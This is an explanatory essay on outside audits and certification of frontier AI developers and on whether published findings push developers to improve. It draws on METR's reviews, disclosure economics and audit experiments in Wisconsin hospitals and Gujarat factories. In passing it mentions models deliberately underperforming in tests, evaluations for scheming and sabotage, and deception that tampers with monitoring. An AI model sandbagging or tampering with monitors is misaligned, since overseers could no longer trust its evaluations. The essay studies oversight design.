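# Public audits and certification of AI developers: whether published findings create pressure to improve

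## What an audit, a certificate and a published finding are

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is an outside party's check of the company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. Developers are companies that train AI models, and frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable ones. Outside checks of these companies are new. Government institutes and a few private organisations test models before release, and since 2025 the nonprofit METR has published reviews of the documents in which developers argue that the risk from their models is low. Under some proposals, such work would lead to certificates.

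*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for how the field should work, sets out two aims that supporters have for audits: to expose faults that developers then fix, and to give customers and investors the confidence to buy and invest. One audit may do both. But a company has to spend money to fix the faults an audit finds, whereas it profits from a good report, and the paper accepts that the two aims sometimes call for different audits.

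### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), runs many evaluations. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and the results contributed to the model's system card, the document on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. According to the summary in Apollo's *Scheming research*, the July 2026 tests gave no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. This comparison does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work or whether the company follows its own rules.

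An audit may include evaluations, but it starts from a claim or a standard. In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the argument relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. The miscount is a small example of an adverse finding, which is an audit result that contradicts the developer's claim or shows that the developer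 missed a standard.

A certificate is a short public statement that an organisation or product met a standard, usually without the findings behind it. A common example is a management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certifier reviews the company's policies, responsibilities and procedures, and if they meet the standard, it issues a document naming the company, the standard and the scope. Customers learn that the company passed, but normally not what the certifier criticised. Because the certificate covers the company's procedures, it does not establish how safe a given model is. METR's published review agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the evidence. A certificate on the same question could have recorded only a pass, and the criticism would have stayed private.

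The phrase "external testing" in a developer's documents can cover several activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, describes three functions for outside assessors in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They may confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with methods they choose themselves, or supply expertise and extra staff. An assessor hired as extra staff is mostly helping the developer with its own testing, and the developer may have made no claim that the result could contradict.

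The weakest part of the definition of an audit is "stated criteria". Financial auditors have accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further, arguing that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". In Cotra's account, companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control remain unsettled. This seems right about the largest risks. It has less force against narrower questions that can be checked without a science of AI risk, as the miscounted survey answer could. Such questions include whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or followed its safety framework, which is its published policy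 on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds.

Few organisations do this work. METR measures the capabilities of frontier models and reviews developers' risk reports, though it has in the past rejected the title of auditor. Apollo Research focuses on deception and sabotage. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. In a survey of developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both government bodies, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

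Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote audits and develop standards for them. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AVERI is a think tank and will not conduct audits itself. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards an auditor would check. Staff of that insurer, METR and Apollo Research helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so its proposal comes partly from people who would carry out audits or rely on them.

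### What an auditor can examine

Members of the public can use a released model and read what the developer has written about it, but an auditor may see far more. Brundage and colleagues list technical material: versions of the model without safety guardrails, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations, training data, logs of training and testing, and records of how the company used its computing power. They also list organisational sources: incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Interviews matter because what staff do under a deadline may differ from the written policy.

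Some developers have given outside reviewers access to non-public material and models. For a pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier alignment assessments, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. For a later review, METR read five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before they answer.

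Outsiders cannot do this checking themselves, and some of the reasons go beyond developers' self-interest. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that developers may use their riskiest systems only internally, where the public cannot test them. They also say that a capable model may deliberately underperform in a test, and that its final answers alone might not reveal this.

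They also describe an "abstraction error" that even a well-informed auditor can make, in which readers take a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, for example, while staff use an internal tool with broader permissions. Or a company might pass a test and then connect the model to a new tool, relax a filter or change which users reach which version. Its public interface could be secure but its storage of model weights poor, so a thief could run the stolen model without the safeguards the auditor praised. They therefore want the company, not the single model, to be the main unit of an audit.

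### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a reader should believe an audit depends on how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, favorable or not, so an auditor could in principle reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor works from | What can still escape | Rough cost |
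|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, company statements taken largely on trust | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to the main systems, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews, repeats of some internal tests | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
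| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

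Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are rough estimates. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1 and recommend that level as a minimum for all frontier AI. They say the leading developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

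At the lower assurance levels, an adverse result is more reliable than a clean one. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says, so a clean result doesn't distinguish a careful company from one that withheld something. But an adverse result means the auditor found a fault even in material the company chose to hand over.

### How a finding becomes public

Readers often have trouble finding out whether an audit or test even took place. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and that system cards differed widely in what they reported. Some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and left out the methods. Sometimes the developer did not name the evaluator, so nobody could ask follow-up questions. The evaluators worked under individual, confidential contracts, and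 they assessed systems at a single point in time, while the companies went on changing them.

Those contracts decide what reaches the public. The terms to look for are these:

- who chooses the auditor, and who pays;
- who may veto the report or redact parts of it;
- who can delay it;
- whether readers learn that any of this happened.

At present the developer generally chooses its auditor and may also pay it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider that last condition necessary but insufficient, since an auditor may still fear losing the next contract, or its access, after an unfavourable report. An unpaid auditor has just as much reason to fear losing access. They want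 payment models that break the financial tie between auditor and developer, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

A veto is the power to stop a report, and a redaction right is the power to remove parts of it before publication. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required assessors to submit publications for its written approval, so OpenAI in effect had both powers. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved a number of reports. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has narrower powers under an agreement it announced that month, which lets six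 METR staff work inside the company as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require redaction of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

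A company that must approve a text can delay its publication without a separate clause allowing it to do so, and a finding about a model becomes much less useful once a successor has replaced that model. Publication can take a long time even without obstruction. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and dealt with the models of 15 July.

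Whether readers know that a report was redacted may matter as much as what was redacted. The excerpts that OpenAI itself disclosed in 2025 classed the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor could not freely have told readers what it had signed. METR has been more open. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) marked five redactions with footnotes, four of them justified by intellectual property and one by public safety. It noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It judged that disclosure would in all five cases have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, but they know where the redactions are and what reasons were given for them.

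The strictest arrangement is unconditional publication, where the company promises before the audit starts that it will publish the result, whatever it is. A promise made after the result is known is worth much less, because the company can choose to make it only when the result is good.

### Pressure, and who could apply it

Pressure means consequences that readers of a finding impose on the developer, or that the developer expects them to impose, and that are serious enough to change what it does. Bad headlines count only if they lead to such a change, and fear of them counts if it leads a company to fix something before the auditors arrive.

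A published finding could lead several groups to act against the developer. Customers can buy from someone else or add conditions to their contracts. Investors can demand a lower price for shares, or sue. Brundage suggested to Kahn that a listed AI company without auditors might face shareholder lawsuits if a failure later lowered its share price. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover. Employees can resign or speak out, regulators can open an inquiry, and legislators can pass a law in response. Rivals can quote the finding to customers, or overtake a developer that has paused to fix the problem.

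Most of the incentives that Brundage described to Kahn are reasons to hire an auditor, and do not yet create pressure from what the auditor finds. A corporate buyer that wants reassurance, or an insurer that wants a formal requirement met before it writes a policy, may be content with a certificate. Companies, meanwhile, have reason to fear the findings. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on outside checks of whether developers follow their own frameworks, lists reputational damage as a drawback that good practice can partly mitigate. But anyone who hopes that publication will discipline developers is relying on some reputational damage to do so.

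Whether published findings improve developers' conduct therefore depends on whether readers penalize the developer for a fault and whether the developer responds by repairing it. A developer under pressure could instead narrow the scope of the next audit, choose a more lenient auditor or make vaguer claims. A repair could also make the report more accurate without changing the model, as it would if Anthropic corrected a miscounted survey answer.

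Developers also fix problems without public pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the British and American institutes found in pre-release testing and that developers then fixed. Outside reviewers of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, recommended changes to the company's method for estimating worst-case misuse. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting others. Frontier audits generally let the company fix faults before the report comes out, so a report that lists no faults may leave out some that the company fixed, perhaps because of a private conversation with the auditor.

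## Theory: why publishing every result should discipline a developer, and when it should not

The theory behind public audits is older than AI, and most of it concerns sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do. An outsider checks the seller, customers see the result and avoid sellers who did badly, and sellers improve in order to keep their customers. For AI developers, the argument needs five premises:

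1. The audit is informative, so developers with weak practices get adverse findings more often than sound ones.
2. The result appears whatever it says.
3. Someone whose decisions matter to the developer reads it.
4. That reader can impose a cost on the developer, and has a reason to.
5. Repairing the fault costs the developer less than bearing that cost, and less than gaming the audit.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. For example, an accurate, public, widely read report changes nothing if its readers have no other supplier to switch to. Public anger changes little if the developer can get a clean report next year by narrowing the audit's scope.

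A simple calculation illustrates the fifth premise. Suppose that a published adverse finding costs a developer an amount L, and that repairing its weak practices would cut the chance of such a finding from 90% to 10%. The repair saves 0.8 × L on average, so a developer that cares only about money will make the repair if it costs less than that. But the developer may be able to cut the chance by just as much by gaming the audit, for example by keeping an embarrassing internal tool out of scope. Heavier penalties make both options more attractive, so they lead to repairs only if the audit is hard to game.

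### Who makes the argument for AI

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) made an early version of this argument in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. Developers had published many statements of ethical principles, but outsiders could not verify whether anyone followed them. An auditor with access to restricted information could check the claims and testify to them. That testimony might then inform lawsuits and the choices of users, employees and investors. Avin and colleagues add that this requires people to trust the auditors and failed audits to carry "meaningful consequences", but they say little about where those consequences would come from.

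In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that pressure to improve can come from customers and investors. Companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks, so developers that can show good audit results should sell more and raise money more cheaply. The paper values an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return may vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. An adverse finding could make a developer less attractive to investors by lowering the expected return or increasing its variation.

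The formula also shows a weakness in the argument, because Tomei and colleagues define E(X) as a private return, which leaves out harm to third parties unless someone adds it. A customer has good reason to punish a developer whose product leaks the customer's data, but much less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers. Many frontier audits examine that second kind of risk. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weakest where supporters of these audits most want it, unless liability law, insurance or regulation puts the cost back on the developer or its backers. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone would protect society.

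*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the most concrete proposal for publishing results. It compares audit systems in fields such as finance, medicine and environmental protection, and recommends that every audit of an algorithm end in a report and every report go into a register. Summaries would be available either to everyone or to vetted applicants. One reason for the proposal is the conduct of companies that sell hiring software, such as HireVue, which commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. With a register, regulators would learn of results directly, and standard-setters could see which faults recur.

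Raji and colleagues propose publishing summaries because full publication may expose trade secrets. They also mention a more lenient model from American accounting regulation, in which inspectors withhold certain criticisms of an audit firm if it fixes the problem within twelve months. Publication then becomes a penalty for failing to fix the problem, which strengthens the incentive in the fifth premise. However, readers cannot distinguish a firm that never had the problem from one that fixed it in time.

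A register would largely satisfy the second premise, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it or that readers have any power over a developer. It also doesn't cover a developer that never commissions an audit. The consequences for that developer depend on how people interpret its silence.

### How silence becomes bad news

Under some conditions, sellers disclose everything voluntarily, so no register is necessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why. Imagine five developers whose safety practices deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, while customers know only the range. If nobody publishes, customers treat every developer as average, at 60, so the developer with 100 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining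 four is then 50, so the developer with 80 publishes too, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 40. The developer with 60 publishes next, then the one with 40. Only the worst stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a developer could not gain by hiding a bad audit, and a law requiring publication would only add expense.

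*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions behind the result, few of which hold for frontier AI. The assumptions are that quality has a single, well-defined dimension; sellers know their own quality; disclosure is free; competitors do not react to one another strategically; customers will always pay something extra for better quality; customers all want the same things; they draw rational conclusions about sellers that disclose nothing; and they know how quality varies across the market.

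If disclosure costs money, only sellers above a certain quality find it worthwhile, so a seller that stays silent may be average rather than bad. Customers may also fail to infer poor quality from silence because they do not know that a rating exists, do not understand it, or assume that a silent seller is as good as the rest. Laboratory experiments have tested how suspicious people are of sellers who do not disclose.

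Sellers' ignorance matters at least as much. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that if some sellers have no information about their own quality, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. Frontier developers are often uninformed in this way, because no one can yet measure some of the largest risks from their models. A developer that publishes nothing may be withholding a bad result or may never have tested for one.

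Competition can also prevent disclosure, even when disclosure is free. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) examines products with several attributes and customers who value those attributes differently. Better information may make customers more sensitive to price, so sellers of both good and bad products may prefer to keep quiet and avoid a price war. Sellers may also keep quiet to protect demand for the whole product category. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A leading AI developer might similarly hesitate to publish a finding that it was safer than its rivals if the same report made customers worry about AI in general.

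These failures are the usual argument for mandatory disclosure, but a company that must publish everything it learns may choose to learn less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A rule that covered only completed audits would similarly give developers a reason to commission fewer audits or ask narrower questions. Requiring disclosure of one measure of quality may also lead companies to put less effort into the others. This is a serious problem for AI safety, because auditors can check some things, such as whether a company ran a promised test, far more easily than others.

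### A worked example

These invented figures illustrate the effect of different publication rules. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 developers have weak practices and 600 have sound ones. An audit gives an adverse finding to 90% of the weak developers and 10% of the sound ones. The reasoning holds for any audit that makes some mistakes.

| Publication rule and what the reader sees | Weak developers | Sound developers | Chance that the developer is weak |
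|---|---|---|---|
| Every result appears; adverse report | 400 × 0.9 = 360 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 | 360 ÷ 420 = 86% |
| Every result appears; clean report | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 600 × 0.9 = 540 | 40 ÷ 580 = 7% |
| Half have secret audits and suppress adverse results; silence | 200 + 180 = 380 | 300 + 30 = 330 | 380 ÷ 710 = 54% |
| Each hires two auditors and publishes only a clean result; clean report | 400 × (1 − 0.9²) = 76 | 600 × (1 − 0.1²) = 594 | 76 ÷ 670 = 11% |

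When every result is published, a reader who starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that a developer is weak raises that to 86% after an adverse report or lowers it to 7% after a favorable one. About one in seven developers with adverse reports is not weak, which is a reason to let developers reply to findings.

In the case of secret audits, half of the developers hire an auditor, regardless of their quality. The 500 that do not are 200 weak developers and 300 sound ones. Among the other 500, auditors give adverse findings to 180 weak developers and 30 sound ones, and all 210 suppress them. The reader therefore sees 710 silent developers and cannot tell which were never audited and which suppressed a finding. The chance that a silent developer is weak is 54%, not much worse than the 40% the reader began with, so silence does little damage to a developer's reputation. Clean reports are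 as reliable as before, since the chance that a developer with one is weak is still 7%.

Letting a developer suppress adverse findings weakens its incentive to fix problems. Suppose customers penalise a developer in proportion to the chance that it is weak. Under full publication, a developer with an adverse finding is 79 percentage points worse off than one with a clean report. If it can suppress the finding, the gap shrinks to 47 points, so the reward for a clean result falls by about two-fifths.

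Readers could recover most of the information they lost without seeing the suppressed reports. If they knew which 500 developers had hired an auditor, they would know that the 210 that published nothing had received adverse findings, and would again put the chance of weakness at 86%. They still would not know what was wrong. This suggests that a register should record each audit when the developer commissions it, as well as the final report. If it recorded only finished reports, a developer could hide an audit by leaving it unfinished.

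Hiring two auditors makes a clean report less informative. A weak developer gets two adverse findings 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so it has a 19% chance of at least one clean report to publish. The chance that a developer with a clean report is weak rises from 7% to 11%, and the number of weak developers with one nearly doubles, from 40 to 76. With five auditors each, 21% of the developers with a clean report would be weak, and with ten it would be 30%. The figure approaches 40% as the number of auditors increases, and at that point a clean report contains no information.

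Of the 670 developers that publish a clean report in the two-auditor case, 490 received two clean results and 180 received one clean and one unfavourable result. Weak and sound developers are equally likely, at 18%, to receive a split result, so a reader who saw both reports would return to the original estimate of 40%. By hiding the unfavourable report, the developer makes an uninformative pair of audits look favourable.

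The calculation assumes that the auditors' errors are independent. If both auditors relied on the same documents, chosen by the developer, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second audit would be less likely to reach a different result. Shopping for an auditor works best where auditors differ in method or strictness, as they probably will in a field without agreed standards.

### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

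So far we have assumed that the auditor writes an honest report and the developer decides whether to publish it. But a certifier also has its own interests, which may lead it to withhold most of what it learned.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Suppose developers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers will pay one dollar per point, and they assume a developer without a certificate is worth nothing. If nearly everyone can pass, a certificate signals average quality and is worth about $50. The certifier can charge almost that much, and all developers will pay, including the worst, because customers would otherwise assume they are worthless. If the certifier published exact scores instead, a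 developer with a score of 30 would not pay $50 to announce it. The best fee would still be $50, but only the top half would buy, so the certifier's income per developer in the market would fall from about $50 to $25.

In that example, developers pay heavily for certificates that give customers almost no information, and nobody has a reason to improve. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) changed one assumption by letting producers choose their quality. The certifier then has to reveal something, since producers would not invest in quality that nobody could see. A monopoly certifier still gives noisy signals, and Dranove and Jin note that sellers invest less in quality than they would if all information were freely available. Such certificates can therefore improve conduct, but by less than open results would.

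Sellers may push in the same direction. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) model sellers who choose both the test and whether to disclose its result, and conclude that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate the market. A social planner would set a higher standard than this market does. AI auditing is closely parallel, because a developer that commissions an audit often has a say in what the auditor tests and what is published.

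A certifier can also have a good reason to use coarse grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2014), a draft of an article published in 2018, assumes that the certifier cares only about informing the public. Certification is voluntary, and applying takes time and effort. Mediocre firms won't apply if the grade would reveal that they are mediocre, but they may apply if a pass puts them in the same category as better firms. The public then gets less precise information about more firms.

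Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that applying costs a firm the equivalent of 40 points. With exact scores, only firms above 80 apply, and the public knows only that the rest are below 80. With a pass mark of 50 instead, every firm above 50 applies, and the average squared error in the public's estimates of quality falls from 427 to 208. An "honors" scheme, which gives a plain pass to firms between 40 and 80 and exact scores to those above 80, reduces the error further, to 107.

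Pass/fail grading has an advantage only if the cost of applying is high. If that cost is 10 points, exact scores leave an error of only about 7, while pass/fail still leaves 208. A frontier developer can easily afford a basic audit, so the fees are unlikely to deter it, although staff time and the risk of leaks may. The argument is also much weaker when grading is compulsory, because a certifier no longer has to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found this pattern in environmental labels from rich countries, where only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact or finely divided grades, but all 5 mandatory ones did.

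Two of the model's assumptions matter more for AI. Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat quality as fixed, so their result concerns what the public learns and leaves open whether anyone improves. With a pass mark, a company well above it gains nothing by improving, and one far below it may not try. They also say their model does not suit cases where one failing attribute fails the whole product, such as a hazardous chemical. Frontier safety looks more like those cases than like an average score, because good documentation does not compensate for model weights that anyone can steal.

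### Shopping for a lenient rater

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition looks much less promising in models inspired by credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, because the seller in these models sees several ratings and chooses which to publish.

In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, which Dranove and Jin summarise, every rating agency is honest and its ratings are right on average. Published ratings are still too high, because issuers pick the most favourable one. If two raters make independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of their two scores exceeds the truth by 5.6 points on average. With three raters, the highest score is 8.5 points too high on average. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the inflation, so issuers gain most from choosing among raters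 when the thing being assessed is hard to measure. Audits of frontier AI are likely to be prone to this problem because their methods are unsettled.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), a version of their 2012 article, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro add rating agencies that may lie. An agency studies an investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, while others trust every rating. An agency that praises a bad investment earns the fee but risks losing future income if the investment defaults. It inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss of future income. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely when more investors are trusting, defaults are rare, or the client is important.

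Frontier AI has all of these features to some degree. Few outsiders can judge a technical report, catastrophic failures are rare or have not happened, and auditors have only a handful of clients. Reputation may be a weak safeguard. Dranove and Jin cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which reputation disciplines rating agencies only if a large part of their income comes from simple assets. An organisation that audits only frontier developers has no such income. But a nonprofit that takes no money from developers does not face the trade-off that Bolton and colleagues describe, though it may still fear losing access.

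Their most surprising result is that two honest agencies can leave investors worse off than one. A second opinion should add information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating to show trusting investors, and in the model the harm outweighs the benefit. Two honest agencies are still better than a single dishonest one. The results seem to differ from Lizzeri's because the models make different assumptions about readers and the publication rule. Competition is harmful when sellers can discard results and some readers do not suspect it, so encouraging more AI auditors to enter the market could backfire if developers kept control over publication.

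In some models, who pays for certification matters less than critics of the present system tend to assume. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification bought by the seller can make a market more transparent than certification bought by the buyer. When sellers buy certification, a missing certificate is a bad sign, whereas a report that one buyer commissions privately gives nobody else such a signal. This advantage depends on an honest certifier and on customers who are suspicious when a certificate is missing.

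Bolton and colleagues recommend three measures together: the issuer should pay before it sees the rating, the agency should automatically publish every rating an issuer requests, and a regulator should oversee the agencies' methods. Payment in advance removes the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but the issuer could still withhold a bad one. Automatic publication prevents that. Oversight is necessary because an agency that has already been paid may do careless work. Like payment in advance, OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on the result addresses only the incentive to give favorable results.

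Even then, as Bolton and colleagues concede, an issuer could informally sound out several agencies and request a rating only from the most encouraging one. A register of commissioned audits would not record those conversations. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself, which researchers tested with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

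## Experiments that varied auditing or publication

The experiments relevant to these theories took place in hospitals, factories, schools and city governments. Most cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of feedback, because organisations also learn about their weaknesses from the public reports. Testing the effect of publication alone requires a comparison group that receives the same kind of findings privately.

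### Public and private reports on Wisconsin hospitals

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, by Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), had such a group. They studied the effects of QualityCounts, a 2001 hospital safety report from the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care around Madison, Wisconsin. The report used state data on deaths and complications to rate 24 hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse in five areas, including maternity and cardiac care. It listed the hospitals by performance and marked the best with a band of colour. The Madison newspaper carried it as an insert, and employers sent it to employees' homes.

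These 24 hospitals were in the public report because they were in the Alliance's area. The researchers randomised only the other 98 general hospitals in the state, some of which received a private report on their own performance and the rest no report. They later dropped seven hospitals for lack of usable data. Only the comparison between a private report and no report is therefore a true experiment. The three groups did not differ significantly in size or past performance, but the Alliance had pressed the 24 hospitals to improve before, which may have made them more responsive.

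About nine months later, Hibbard and colleagues asked hospital managers which of seven kinds of work they were doing to improve maternity care. Hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4, those with a private report 2.5 and those with no report 2.0. The gap was much wider for work on heavy bleeding after delivery, the problem that hospitals blamed for low maternity scores. Among low-scoring hospitals, 88% of those in the public report were working to reduce this bleeding, compared with 27% of those with a private report and 9% of those with no report.

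Managers reported these figures about their own efforts. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) tracked patient outcomes over two years. Eight hospitals in the public report started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, and only one still had such a score at the end. Among the hospitals that received private reports, two-thirds of the 15 that started with low scores still scored worse than expected, as did almost as large a share of the 12 low-scoring hospitals that received no report.

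The advantage of public over private reports is less certain than it appears from those numbers. After the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much scores varied, hospitals in both the public and private report groups had improved more than hospitals with no report, but the difference between public and private was not significant. This was because the maternity rating of one large regional hospital in the public report had got worse. Without that hospital, the average improvement on the researchers' scale was 0.69 for public reports, 0.37 for private ones and 0.10 for none, and all the differences were significant. But the only reason to leave it out was that it did not fit the pattern, and large hospitals treat many patients.

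Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients towards better-rated hospitals. Most local doctors practised at only one hospital, so changing hospitals would usually have meant changing doctors too. Managers had told the researchers that the report would affect their hospitals' public image but not their market share. The researchers conclude that hospitals were probably protecting their reputations, which also matter for donations and for relations with doctors.

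Managers also had reason to act because they expected another public report in two years. The Alliance never released one, so expecting it may have been enough to prompt them to act. When the researchers asked managers how their scores would improve, 15% mentioned only changes in how the hospital coded its cases, rather than better treatment of patients.

Research on public reporting across health care is mixed. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results in 14 of 27 studies. *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting* notes that few studies of transparency are randomised trials. The Wisconsin study is therefore unusually informative, despite its flaws.

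### Who hired, paid and checked the auditors in Gujarat

Unlike Wisconsin's hospitals, which had no say in who rated them, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for this on average, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

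Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could neither look for a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one.
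- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements, whatever they found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

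The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, but the colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

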